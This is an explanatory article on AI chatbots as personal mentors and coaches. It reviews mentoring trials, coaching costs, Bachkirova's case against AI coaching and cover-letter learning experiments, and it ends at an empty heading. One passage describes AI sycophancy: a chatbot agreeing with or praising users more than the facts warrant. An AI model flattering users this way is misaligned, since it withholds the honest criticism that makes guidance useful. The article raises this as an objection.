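# AI systems as personal mentors: whether they widen access to expert guidance

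## What is an AI mentor, and what is the argument for it?

An AI mentor is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that someone uses for the guidance a mentor or coach would give. For example, a warehouse worker who wants an office job but knows nobody who has one might paste her cover letter into a chatbot and ask what a hiring manager would dislike about it. She might also rehearse the short talk she has to give at the interview and ask which questions could follow. Then she might ask how to move into logistics planning and whether an evening course would be worth the money. Someone with a former boss or an aunt in the trade would take these questions to them. The chatbot answers within seconds, free or for a modest subscription.

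A mentor is ordinarily a more experienced person who guides someone's development over time through advice, criticism, example and introductions. A coach helps a person reach a chosen goal or improve a skill through practice, questions and feedback, and may never have done the client's job. The *2023 ICF Global Coaching Study*, the International Coaching Federation's survey of the profession, defines the coach's task as supporting the client's existing skills and resources. A tutor teaches a defined subject, such as algebra or French, one to one. The applicant wants a mentor's judgement about careers and a coach's help with the talk, and she needs no special product for either. Amit Mohindra, who wrote a report on AI coaching for the Conference Board, a business research group, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that anyone can open a general chatbot and ask it to behave like an executive coach.

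The program behind a chatbot is a language model. Its developers first train it on a large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. They then train it further to give responses that people want. To answer the applicant, the model starts with her letter and question, computes how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. The initial training text includes cover letters, career guides and hiring managers' complaints, so a likely continuation often resembles what a competent adviser would write.

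That process does not qualify a language model as an adviser. A credential certifies that a person has trained or practised to some standard, and the issuing body can usually withdraw it. A language model gives career advice without having had a career, and no professional body oversees it. In coaching, the difference from humans is smaller than this suggests. Smith and Rickard (2025) point out in *Young people are using AI coaches*, a University of Melbourne article, that human coaching is already poorly regulated. Most coaches hold a certificate (85% in the 2023 survey), but from coaching organisations rather than a state licensing board.

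Many people already ask AI for advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes online surveys by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice, 82% had used it to look up information and 33% had used it as a companion. The 68% covers advice of every kind, so the share who use AI as a mentor is presumably lower. Only 20% of those in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports Pew Research Center findings that 49% of American adults use chatbots, and that 10% of all adults, or 20% of those under 30, turn to them for emotional support or advice.

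### The argument in four premises

The claim that this use widens access to expert guidance depends on four premises:

1. Expert guidance improves people's outcomes.
2. Expert guidance is scarce and unevenly distributed.
3. AI supplies enough of what makes the guidance valuable.
4. People who lack guidance can use the AI, and will use it well.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If human mentors did little good, a cheap substitute would be unlikely to do more. The chatbot also doesn't widen access to expert guidance if people without mentors don't use it.

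Business schools and coaching researchers have both made versions of the argument. *AI and the Future of Executive Coaching*, an article in INSEAD Knowledge, published by the business school INSEAD, calls traditional executive coaching a luxury good, at hundreds or thousands of dollars an hour, and predicts that AI will bring it to middle managers and junior staff. Its author accepts premise 3 only in part. The author sees AI as a sparring partner that is always available, patient with repetition, and good for rehearsing a hard conversation, but argues that a human coach also holds people to their commitments, because they feel bad about disappointing someone they trust.

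Nicky Terblanche, a coaching researcher, has argued that AI could make coaching more affordable and widely available. Terblanche and colleagues also reported in 2022 that AI coaches could improve goal attainment much as human coaches do, though the AI lacked empathy. Brown, Orozco and Lloyd (2025) cite both points in a study of an AI coach made by their employer. Participants watched or read a sample coaching session and rated the coach. They rated the AI well, but none of them received any coaching.

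### How researchers test guidance

Ratings and satisfaction surveys are the easiest evidence to collect. In Conference Board research that Jacobs cites, 89% of people who had used an AI coach said the session produced specific, useful next steps, and 91% said they would use it again. A coach that is agreeable but gives poor advice might get similar scores. Comparing people who have mentors with those without is hardly more reliable, because people who find a mentor may be more outgoing or have better-connected parents, and might have done well anyway.

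A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that later differences can be attributed to the conditions. One such trial, begun in 1991, included 1,138 American children aged 10 to 16 who had applied to Big Brothers Big Sisters, a charity that pairs young people, mostly from low-income, single-parent homes, with adult volunteers. Researchers randomly assigned each child either to have the charity look for a mentor at once or to spend 18 months on a waiting list. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring* (2026), a funder's review of the research, reports that more than two decades later, 61% of the first group had enrolled in college at some point, compared with 51% of the waiting-list group. Only 78% of the first group got a mentor, but the researchers counted the whole group. Leaving out the children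 without mentors would have brought back the original problem, because children who end up with a mentor may differ from those who do not.

The same trial also shows why a single positive result deserves some caution. The researchers measured 48 outcomes after 18 months and found statistically significant benefits on eight. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in 20. Among 48 outcomes, we would expect two or three significant gaps by chance alone, so some of the eight may be flukes.

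Trials measure different things in different units, so researchers often convert their results to an effect size, written d or given in standard deviations. The effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. If writers with a coach average 65 points on a test, writers without one average 60, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect size is 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

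The measured benefit of an AI mentor depends heavily on whether people are tested while using it or afterward. Unaided performance is how well a person does a task once the AI's help is gone. A job applicant's letter may improve a great deal while a chatbot corrects it, but the next letter she writes alone may be no better than her old ones. The corrected letter matters most if she needs this one job, while the letter she writes alone is the better measure if the aim is to develop her as a writer.

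### Does expert guidance improve outcomes?

*Meet Your Future* (Alfonsi, Namubiru and Spaziani, 2025) reports the trial closest to the applicant's situation. It involved 1,111 vocational students in Uganda who were about to look for work. A randomly chosen group got mentors who had recently gone from training to work successfully. A year after graduation, the mentored students earned 18% more than the others.

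The researchers recorded more than 350 hours of conversations between students and mentors to examine why mentoring helped. Mentors had corrected the students' expectations and encouraged them to keep going, and the researchers ruled out job referrals and better search technique as explanations. Among students without a mentor, 94% overestimated what their first job would pay. Mentored students cut the lowest wage they would accept by 32%, turned down fewer offers, and then moved up faster from poorly paid first jobs. Some of the mentored students, again chosen at random, also received about $12 to spend on job search. Their conversations included less encouragement and more search tips, and they benefited less after a year.

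This result supports the case for AI in one way, because the mentors contributed conversation, which a chatbot can supply at any length. But the conversation included unwelcome news about pay, delivered by someone who had started out in the same position. The result doesn't show whether students would have accepted that news from a program, and mentoring also involves other functions.

Other evidence for premise 1 is positive but less consistent. *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors* (Bell and Petkova, 2023), the long-run follow-up that produced the American trial's college result, found no significant effect on average earnings or employment between the ages of 25 and 30. A second trial of the same programme, partly funded by Arnold Ventures, followed 1,358 young people for four years. Violent delinquency was lower among those offered a mentor (30% against 43%), but that group also had more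 people missing from the follow-up.

There is less research on coaching adults. In *Workplace coaching*, Cannon-Bowers, Bowers and colleagues (2023) pooled earlier studies and found that coaching has positive effects in organisations, but noted that it has been the subject of little empirical research for such a popular practice. A second pooled analysis, *The effects of executive coaching on behaviors, attitudes, and personal characteristics*, used only randomised trials and also found coaching effective, especially for changing behaviour. Executive coaching is typically given to leaders, so these results may not apply to a warehouse worker.

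### Who has a mentor, and what does a coach cost?

The best figures on access to mentors come from the United States. Garringer and Benning (2023), in *Who Mentored You?*, surveyed 2,639 Americans for MENTOR, an organisation that campaigns for more mentoring. They counted mentors assigned by a programme as well as those people had found themselves, such as a teacher or family friend. Of respondents aged 18 to 24, 62% had had a mentor at some point between the ages of 6 and 21. About 66% remembered a time when they had wanted a mentor but had none. Respondents aged 18 to 21 were six percentage points less likely to have had a mentor than people of that age in a similar survey from 2013.

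Income is related to who has a mentor, but less consistently than the access argument suggests. In the 2013 survey, about a third of young people, and roughly half of the poorest, had never had a mentor. In the newer survey, people from lower-income homes were again more likely to remember going without one. But Garringer and Benning also found that mentoring had declined among young people from wealthier households, while programmes had reached more of those from middle- and low-income households. People who had had a mentor were also more likely than others to recall an unmet need, perhaps because they knew what they were missing. The survey covered childhood and youth, so it gives only indirect evidence about adults who want to change career.

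A one-hour coaching session for adults cost an average of $244 in 2022, according to the International Coaching Federation, with regional averages ranging from $114 in Latin America and the Caribbean to $277 in Western Europe. Coaches said that someone else, typically an employer, paid for 57% of their clients. Of the coaches surveyed, 56% worked mainly with managers or executives, and about one client in five was under 35. These figures come from coaches' own answers, and 77% of respondents belonged to the federation, so cheaper and less formal coaches may be missing.

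Coaches are also few. The International Coaching Federation's *2025 ICF Global Coaching Study* put the worldwide total at 122,974. In the 2023 study, about 60% of coaches worked in North America or Western Europe and fewer than 5% in the Middle East and Africa. The same study estimated that 99,100 coaches had active clients in 2022, with an average of about 12 clients each. Multiplying those figures gives a rough estimate of 1.2 million people with a coach at any one time, a very small share of the world's adults.

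Mentoring costs money even when the mentors are volunteers. Big Brothers Big Sisters spends around $4,000 to $6,000 per young person, according to Arnold Ventures, on a programme whose staff screen the volunteers, make the matches and check on them every month. Each mentor can also help only a limited number of people well. In the Ugandan trial, Alfonsi and colleagues found that mentors did best with one to three students and became less effective with more. A chatbot has no such limit, which is the main reason to expect that AI could change who gets guidance.

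### Three objections

Premises 1 and 2 therefore have reasonable support, at least for some kinds of guidance. Most of the dispute is about premises 3 and 4.

Critics worry that people may rely on the AI so much that their own skill or judgement weakens or never develops. This worry about dependence challenges premise 4, that people will use the AI well. Smith and Rickard describe preliminary research by Samantha-Kaye Johnston, also at Melbourne, in which teachers said that students who use AI coaches become unwilling to think. Teachers' impressions are weak evidence, and trials that measure how well people perform without the AI are a better test.

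Another objection is that an AI mentor may agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the work deserve, which researchers call sycophancy. Training a model to give responses people want can encourage sycophancy, since people often like praise. Smith and Rickard warn that poorly designed AI could, like social media algorithms, reinforce users' thinking instead of challenging it. This is an objection to premise 3, because honest criticism is part of what makes guidance valuable. The Ugandan trial suggests that an adviser who simply agreed with students would have left out much of what helped, since nearly all those without a mentor were too optimistic about their first wage.

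The last objection is false authority. A user can tell a chatbot to adopt the persona of a celebrated editor or a dead statesman, and the reply then appears under the name of someone who never wrote or approved it. This too challenges premise 3, since the name adds no expertise to what the model would otherwise produce. It also bears on premise 4, because the applicant has no one in the trade to ask whether the advice is sound, so she may have little to go on except the name.

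## Which parts of a mentor's work can an AI do?

Mentors do several different jobs, and an AI that does one of them well may be useless for another. *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (National Academies, 2019) traces the usual way of dividing the work to Kathy Kram, a management scholar who separated career functions from psychosocial ones in research published in 1983. According to *Cultivating Diverse Forms and Functions of Mentoring Relationships Within Academia*, a chapter on mentoring in universities, career functions help a person learn how things are done and advance, while psychosocial functions build a sense of competence and a clear professional identity.

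| Function | What the mentor does | What it takes besides conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Puts the person forward for jobs and promotions | Standing with the people who decide |
| Exposure | Brings the person's work to the notice of senior people | Contacts |
| Coaching | Gives advice, feedback and practice | Knowledge of the work |
| Protection | Steps in or takes the blame when a dispute could do damage | Power in the organisation |
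| Challenging assignments | Hands over demanding work, with training and feedback | Authority over real work |
| Role modelling | Sets an example to imitate | A working life the person can observe |
| Acceptance | Shows respect for the person and confidence in them | A judgement the person has reason to value |
| Counselling | Talks through worries that affect work | Discretion, and often a shared history |
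| Friendship | Enjoys the person's company | A shared history, and liking on both sides |

Of the five career functions, only coaching can be done entirely through conversation. Randel (2020) describes sponsorship as the openly instrumental part of mentoring, which speeds up access to influential networks and better jobs. Herminia Ibarra, in *How to do sponsorship right*, calls its central activity public advocacy, in which senior people speak up for juniors and use their own power to get them opportunities. A chatbot can draft a recommendation for the warehouse worker, but nobody at the logistics firm owes it a favour. It can invent a delivery schedule for her to practise on, but it can't put her in charge of the real one. It can't protect her either, though EDUCAUSE's *Types of Mentoring Functions* includes the warning that a mentor's protection can smother people or keep them from work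 that would have earned them recognition.

These gaps matter more in some settings than in others. The Ugandan mentors raised their students' earnings through conversation, without job referrals. In a large company, where promotion depends on who has noticed you, sponsorship may matter much more.

Software engineers already use AI for some of the coaching a mentor would provide. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), senior engineers regarded AI as a fallback when no human mentor was available, and juniors took basic questions to it first, especially those that needed little context. One engineer recalled that seniors at a previous company had complained about constant questions, many of which AI later answered. But asking senior colleagues questions also helps juniors become known to them, so juniors who ask AI instead may lose some exposure.

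The psychosocial functions are harder to sort. Language models easily write warm, encouraging replies, and Lee and Esposito (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as a Mentor Resource*, found that students often misjudged whether a mentoring reply came from a human or an AI when it moved them emotionally. So an AI can produce the wording of acceptance and counselling, but the wording may not be enough. When a planner who has trained ten beginners praises the applicant, she learns how she compares with them, and she knows that the planner could have withheld the praise. Role modelling and friendship need a person with a life of their own.

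A person can get the nine functions from more than one source. Higgins and Kram's *Reconceptualizing Mentoring at Work* describes the traditional mentor as a senior person in the same organisation who gives plenty of both kinds of help, and proposes looking instead at a network of people who each contribute something. An AI could join such a network without replacing the rest of it.

### Bachkirova's case against AI coaching

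Tatiana Bachkirova, a professor of coaching psychology at Oxford Brookes University, argues in *Why Coaching Needs Real Intelligence, Not Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that even in coaching, AI alone "cannot, in principle" provide a service equivalent to a human's. She is writing about organisational coaching, which an employer usually pays for. She doesn't object to using AI as a supplement, which she compares to keeping a reflective diary.

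Bachkirova's argument starts by defining coaching as a joint inquiry, in which coach and client think together about what the client has lived through. *Why AI won't replace the human coach*, an article about her views from the business school HEC Paris, adds to the definition a relationship of trust with a contract and explicit ethics, and constant adaptation to the client's situation. In *'AI coaching'*, Bachkirova and Kemp (2024) had already concluded that stand-alone AI doesn't meet the definition and needs a different name. Bachkirova then argues that joint inquiry takes a kind of intelligence that AI lacks.

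She argues that part of that intelligence comes from having a body. Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, she holds that people grasp a situation as a whole before they analyse its details, and that coaches spot patterns in a client's life this way. This looks like the weakest premise in her argument. One of her examples is that AI cannot pass CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out bots, but AI systems now solve many of them. Even if people understand one another through their bodies, something without a body might reach similar conclusions in another way.

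Her premise about meaning is that intelligence includes deciding which problems are worth solving and how much to give up to solve them. She argues that an AI produces language without understanding it, so it can't help someone work out whether a promotion is worth wanting. Philosophers disagree about whether language models understand anything. But a question can be useful even if its source doesn't understand it, as a card drawn at random from a deck of coaching questions might be.

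The literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin wrote that a thought becomes a genuine idea only in living contact with someone else's thought, and Bachkirova also argues that AI merely imitates such contact. But people change their minds by reading books, whose authors can't reply to them, and a chatbot trained on many people's writing can at least respond to what the client has just said.

The premise about ethics is stronger. Coaches constantly make moral judgements, which Bachkirova thinks depend on subjectivity, dignity and desire. Regardless, a program can't take responsibility for the harm its advice causes. HEC Paris also reports her concern that an employer's AI coach will help staff put up with a bad workplace, whereas a human coach could point out that the workplace is the problem. That danger comes from who builds and pays for the system, so it doesn't show what AI can do in principle.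 Bachkirova acknowledges that human coaches face a similar risk, since employers pay them too.

Finally, she argues that being human is necessary for good coaching but not sufficient, since a good coach also needs education, continuing development and ethical maturity. In her view, AI lacks the necessary conditions, and better software wouldn't supply them. This makes her claim one of principle, and it is only as strong as her premises about body, meaning, dialogue and ethics.

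### Does the learner need the relationship?

If a chatbot helps the warehouse worker get a better job, she may not care whether it meets a definition of coaching. In a systematic review of research on AI coaching, Passmore and Olafsson found that AI coaches can be effective and can be as competent as human coaches at specific tasks.

AI systems have also improved at what assessors look for. In 2023 an assessor for the International Coaching Federation judged that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, fell short of the standard for the federation's lowest credential. For a later study, *'Getting better all the time'*, Passmore, Tee and Rutschmann recruited 43 managers and had trained assessors judge a real session with an AI coaching agent. The agent met that standard. Bachkirova and Kemp had cited the GPT-4 result as a bad sign for AI, but they also argue that coaching is more than a set of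 observable behaviours. If so, the earlier failure was weak support for their case, and the later pass shouldn't persuade them.

According to HEC Paris, Bachkirova argues that performance isn't the real issue. She compares AI coaching to driving and human coaching to walking. Both have a starting point and a destination, but a car is the wrong tool where there are no roads. The comparison implies that AI may do well where the steps are known. Rewriting a cover letter is such a case, but deciding whether to leave a secure job for a risky one may not be. Trials could help determine which tasks suit AI.

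Researchers running a trial first have to choose which effect to measure. Earlier research on Vici, an AI coach, tested goal attainment, resilience, wellbeing and stress, and found a significant benefit only for goal attainment. But someone who reaches a goal she should have dropped is no better off, and Bachkirova and Kemp argue that coaching is about more than reaching goals.

Another reply is that the relationship produces the effect. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why AI Won't Replace Human Coaches* draws on psychotherapy research in which the alliance between therapist and client (shared goals, agreed tasks and the quality of their connection) was the strongest predictor of good outcomes. But clients may rate the relationship more highly because they are improving. A person can also agree on goals and tasks with a program, though it is less clear that they can form a connection with it.

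Bachkirova and Kemp also warn that "democratising" coaching could leave powerful people with human coaches and everyone else with a poor substitute. This is a fair worry about employers who replace human coaches with software. But the applicant would never have had a coach, so their alternative to the chatbot is no help at all.

### Can an AI pass on what experts can't explain?

A mentor also has tacit knowledge, which experts can use but can't fully explain. An experienced planner may see at a glance that a schedule will fail but struggle to say why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". Apprentices pick up some of this knowledge by watching. An AI trained on text seems to be at a disadvantage, since its sources are largely what people managed to write down.

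*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could extract such knowledge from records of experts at work. The records were online maths tutoring conversations with children in the first to fifth grades. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write its own guides under three conditions: with no conversations to learn from, with 320 conversations, and with the same 320 but a limit of three steps.

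They first gave the guides to GPT-4o itself and had it respond to pupils' mistakes in 122 new conversations. Without a guide, it tended to give the solution away. When a pupil answered 99 to 6 × 9 + 2, it worked through the sum and gave the answer, 56. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. Replies based on the unrestricted guide from conversations scored 0.25 points higher than those based on the experts' guide, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

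The second experiment is closer to mentoring, because people used the guides. Cho and colleagues randomly assigned online participants with no experience of maths tutoring to one of the four guides or to none. The 456 people in the final sample each replied to five pupils' mistakes. The researchers measured how far the participants' replies fell short of an expert's, averaged across usefulness and caring.

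| Guide given to the novices | Average gap from experts (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by the model without conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by the model from conversations, three steps only | 0.46 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by the model from conversations, no limit on steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the best guide scored about as well as the experts, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups were equal. The best guide did better than the experts' guide mainly on caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. The model's guide told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, whereas the experts' guide mentioned encouragement only as one option among many.

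This is a modest sort of tacit knowledge, since many teaching manuals recommend praising effort. A language model also did the scoring, and it may favor warm phrasing. The researchers repeated the analysis with other models and asked eight tutors to rate a sample without knowing which condition each reply came from, but they didn't measure whether pupils learned more. The study shows most clearly that the model needed the conversations, since without them its guide was no better than the experts' account of themselves. Tutoring by text leaves a full record, but much of what a logistics planner knows may never be written down.

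### How human feedback differs from a chatbot's

Knowing a subject and knowing how to help someone learn it are different skills. *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (Ahn, Bach and colleagues, 2026) compared how human experts and ChatGPT gave feedback on charts in 24 conversations. Twelve people who make data visualisations each discussed the same chart once with an expert and once with ChatGPT, for up to 12 minutes each time.

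They sorted the feedback using cognitive apprenticeship, a teaching model that adapts craft apprenticeship to mental work. Because an apprentice can't watch an editor think the way they could watch a tailor cut cloth, the teacher has to make the reasoning explicit. One of the model's six methods is "coaching," which has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use.

| Method | What happens | Human experts | ChatGPT |
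|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The mentor demonstrates or suggests a solution | 23 | 73 |
| Coaching | The mentor assesses the learner's current attempt | 9 | 5 |
| Scaffolding | The mentor gives hints, principles or partial help | 32 | 0 |
| Articulation | The learner explains their goals and reasoning | 15 | 0 |
| Reflection | The learner compares their approach with another | 3 | 0 |
| Exploration | The learner pursues problems independently | 4 | 0 |

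ChatGPT mostly gave solutions. The human experts suggested solutions too, but they also asked what the chart was for and gave hints. They acknowledged that a problem was hard 23 times, compared with twice for ChatGPT.

Ahn and colleagues then wrote instructions to make ChatGPT behave more like the experts, and called the result DesignMentor. It first describes the chart, then asks about the user's goals and audience and narrows the problem to specific questions. Next it assesses the design, offers hints and principles, and shows a solution only if the user still needs one. Finally, it asks the user to compare the new plan with the old chart and decide what to do next. One user wanted to show how three groups' engagement had changed during the pandemic. DesignMentor pointed out that the chart's scale made the groups hard to compare, and she worked out for herself that each group needed its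 own scale.

The researchers asked 24 practitioners to discuss a chart of their own with both DesignMentor and ordinary ChatGPT, for ten minutes each and in varying order. On a five-point scale, participants rated DesignMentor higher for making them aware of their own design decisions (4.16 against 2.92, effect size 0.85) and for clarifying their goals (4.28 against 3.32). They rated the two almost equally for identifying next steps. Several published counts of DesignMentor's behaviour exactly match the earlier counts for human experts, which suggests a copying error, so the ratings are more reliable evidence.

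Preferences depended on how far along the work was. Everyone still exploring ideas preferred DesignMentor, as did 91% of those developing a chart. Among those evaluating a nearly finished chart, 64% preferred ordinary ChatGPT. One participant called explaining everything to DesignMentor a waste of time and just wanted answers. The groups were small, so these percentages are rough. The study also didn't measure the quality of the revised charts or what people could later do alone. It does show that some of the difference between chatbots and mentors comes from how chatbots behave by default, which written instructions can change. But someone who has never had a mentor may not know to tell a chatbot to ask questions before it gives answers.

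### Can researchers measure mentorship?

*Beyond Factual QA* (Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MentorQA, a test set for scoring AI mentors so that developers can improve them. The paper defines mentorship value as information that helps learners grow through advice, perspective or practical guidance. A language model produced the test set's 8,990 pairs of questions and answers from 120 videos of mentors and other experienced speakers, in English, Chinese, Hindi and Romanian.

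The researchers compared four ways of organising the model's work. In the most elaborate, separate copies of the model divided a transcript by topic, proposed questions, scored them for mentorship value and answered the best ones. Topics with consistently high-scoring questions received more of the 20 question slots available for each video. Twelve people then rated a sample of 240 question-and-answer pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The odds of an answer getting a higher mentorship rating were almost nine times as great with the most elaborate method as when the model did everything in one pass.

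The raters didn't agree closely about what good mentorship was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they reached 0.39 for questions and 0.35 for answers. The winning method also chose its questions for their mentorship value, and a question that invites advice is more likely to get an answer that sounds like a mentor's. For instance, a brief reply about the limits of AI in rarely written languages scored 2, while a four-point list on working with native speakers scored 5. No learner brought their own problem or tried to follow the advice, so the scores measure how much a text resembles mentoring, not whether it helps anyone.

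### AI as a mentor's assistant

An AI can also support a human mentor. *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?* (2026) proposes giving AI the tasks that people can check against an objective standard and leaving personal development to human mentors. In Oxford Brookes University's interview *Why AI can't replace the human touch in coaching*, even Bachkirova said that AI can help clients prepare for human coaching.

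*AI That Helps Us Help Each Other* (Huang, Easterday and Gerber, 2025) describes a trial of a chatbot with one mentor and 11 novice founders at a university centre for new businesses in summer 2024. Before each meeting, the chatbot asked the founder about the business, its customers and current plans. It compared the answers with a list of common risks, based on observations of real mentoring, and questioned the founder about any that seemed to apply. The founder chose which risks to discuss. The mentor then saw a summary, the full conversation, suggested approaches and the risks the founder had left out.

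Several founders said the questions exposed problems they had missed or avoided. One, who wanted to connect artists with local fairs, hadn't considered how to reach the artists. What founders left out was also useful to the mentor. When one founder skipped the risk of untested assumptions, the mentor suspected he was afraid to show his idea to anyone. The founder confirmed this in their meeting and explained that people had stolen his ideas before. He had also admitted difficulties to the chatbot that he usually hid from mentors. The AI collected the information, but a human mentor had to guess what the omission meant and raise it tactfully.

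The system made mistakes, often because founders typed short answers out of habit, which led it to flag risks they had already dealt with. It also missed that one founder's partners were pursuing separate ideas, because its list contained nothing about teamwork. The mentor added that risk afterwards. Some founders and the mentor distrusted the system's judgement, and the mentor spent a good part of the early conversation checking its reports. A founder without a mentor would have had to catch these errors alone. A trial with Kenyan business owners, discussed later, tested how AI advice affects people in that position.

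The mentor and the founders both said the meetings were more focused than earlier ones, but the study had no comparison group and relied on one mentor's way of working. Huang and colleagues also didn't test whether the preparation would let the mentor take on more founders. The Ugandan mentors became less effective with more than three students each, so a tool that raised that limit could bring human mentoring to people who now go without it.

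## Does coaching from an AI make people better writers?

The closest test of this question used a task much like the warehouse worker's. In *Coach not crutch* (2025, revised February 2026), Lira, Rogers and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 7,000 people. Participants practised rewriting cover letters, some with an AI tool and some without, and then rewrote a new letter alone. Those who had practised with AI wrote better letters on average, although they had put less effort into practising.

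Most people expect AI to hinder learning. In the researchers' survey with Gallup, 79% of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28 agreed that AI makes people lazier, and 62% agreed that it makes people learn less. The researchers also showed 150 people the design of one experiment, and 65% predicted that people would learn more by practising alone than by practising with AI.

### How the experiments worked

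Each participant first spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter, which gave the researchers a baseline. Everyone then took a short lesson in five principles from *Writing for Busy Readers*, a book that Rogers co-wrote:

1. **Less is more.** Use few words, make few points and ask for little.
2. **Make reading easy.** Choose familiar words and keep sentences short.
3. **Design for easy navigation.** Put the main information where a reader will see it at once, and keep related points together.
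4. **Use enough formatting but no more.** Bold a few key phrases, for example, but not half the page.
5. **Make responding easy.** Leave the reader as little work as possible.

Next came practice on a second letter, with chance deciding who practised in which way. The AI tool had two boxes. The user put a letter in the left-hand box, and a version that applied the five principles appeared on the right. Suppose the warehouse worker pasted in this sentence:

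> I am writing to express my strong interest in the position of logistics planner, for which I believe that the six years I have spent in a busy warehouse environment, during which I have been responsible for drawing up the weekly loading schedule and have also trained a number of new staff, make me a very suitable candidate, and I would welcome the opportunity to discuss my application at any time that is convenient for you.

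The tool might return something like this:

> I am applying for the logistics planner job. In six years at a warehouse, I have planned the weekly loading schedule and trained new staff. To arrange an interview, please call the number above.

The rewrite cuts 76 words to 33. It names the job in a short opening sentence, turns her experience into a list that a manager can scan, and ends with one thing for the manager to do. The tool doesn't explain these changes or ask her anything. Like ChatGPT with the chart designers, it just gives her a solution, so the experiments also test whether people can learn from being given one.

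Finally, participants had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI and with copying and pasting disabled. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each letter from 0 to 10 on each principle, and the researchers averaged the five scores. They also showed pairs of letters to separate readers, who didn't know how the writers had practised, and asked which letter would make them more likely to offer an interview.

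### How much people learned

| People in the experiment | AI practice compared with | AI group's lead on the unaided test (d) | Share of interview choices won (AI group against the other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,238 | Practising alone | 0.38 | 54% against 50% |
| 2,238 | No practice | 0.47 | 54% against 47% |
| 2,997 | Feedback from professional editors | 0.20 | 51% against 51% |
| 2,997 | Google results for cover letter examples | 0.46 | 51% against 47% |
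| 2,003 | Practising alone | 0.34 | 51% against 47% |
| 2,003 | Only seeing an AI example | About 0 | 51% against 52% |

In the experiment with 2,238 people, the AI group averaged 5.01 points on the unaided test and the group that practised alone averaged 4.53. During practice, when the AI group could still use the tool, the gap was three times as wide (6.05 against 4.58). So about two thirds of the advantage disappeared with the tool, and the remaining third was what people had learned. Among the 87% of participants who returned the next day, the AI group still led by 0.41 standard deviations.

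People who practised alone did hardly better than people who didn't practise (d = 0.09, not significant). A few minutes of unguided rewriting is therefore a weak baseline, but it is what someone without an editor can do alone.

The AI group spent slightly less time practising (3.7 minutes against 4.2) and rated their own effort lower. Lira and colleagues report that they made about a quarter as many keystrokes, although the plain averages in the paper's supplement are much closer, at 383 and 431. The lower figure seems to come from using a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to a few very heavy typists. In the AI group, 95% edited the tool's text before handing it in. Using the tool did not inflate their sense of progress, since they thought they had learned about as much as the other groups did.

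The comparison with editors matters most for the argument about access. All 2,997 participants in that experiment first rewrote a letter alone, then revised it with the AI tool, Google results or a professional editor. The editors (49 according to the paper, 44 according to its supplement) averaged 25 years' experience and returned both comments and a rewritten letter. On the new letter, the AI group scored slightly higher than the editors' group, but readers were equally willing to interview people from either group.

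The researchers then ran the letters that the editors had worked on through the AI tool. Readers preferred the AI's version about twice as often as the editor's. However, the AI's pupils were no more persuasive than the editors' pupils when writing alone.

Even if the tool only matched the human editors, that would support the claim that AI widens access. The researchers paid editors $100 for 20 letters, or $5 a letter, and asked them to spend about seven minutes on each, while the tool took seconds. But a seven-minute edit from a stranger is only a small part of what an editor could offer a writer over months, and the experiment didn't test the rest.

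### Why less effort can teach more

Lira and colleagues explain their results with a model in which skill depends on effort and the learning environment, meaning the quality of what a learner has to learn from. AI should reduce learning by lowering effort but increase it by supplying good examples, so whether people end up better or worse depends on which effect is larger. In the first experiment, people who practised alone improved by 0.32 points per minute of practice, and those who practised with the AI tool improved by 0.61.

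In the experiment with 2,003 people, one group only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten. They practised for about three minutes less than people who worked alone, but scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the unaided test. They also did as well as people who had used the tool themselves, both immediately and a day later. Advice like "less is more" is hard to apply, and a good example shows what it means for a cover letter.

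This supports the part of the model about examples, but it weakens the case that AI was necessary. The researchers credit examples that AI tailors to each learner. Yet in the first experiment only 10% of the tool's users changed the supplied letter before submitting it, so most saw a rewrite of the same stock text rather than of their own work. A textbook with good before-and-after letters might teach as much. People with Google results also had free examples. They learned less, but half of them browsed for no more than 1.3 minutes. A textbook can't rewrite the learner's own letter, but it is unclear from the experiments how much that adds.

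The research also included a small test of coaching in the usual sense. After handing in their practice letters, people who had worked alone saw a comment from GPT-4o that praised something, identified the principle the letter most needed and reworded one passage. They still did barely better than people who had skipped practice. One comment is very little coaching, but people in this test appear to have learned more from a complete example than from a critique.

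That may not hold for other subjects. The researchers point out that the answer to a maths or programming problem often doesn't show how to reach it, whereas a finished cover letter shows most of what made it good. Longer writing may be more like maths, since a reader can see that a persuasive essay is well organised without knowing how the writer found the argument.

### What the scores leave out

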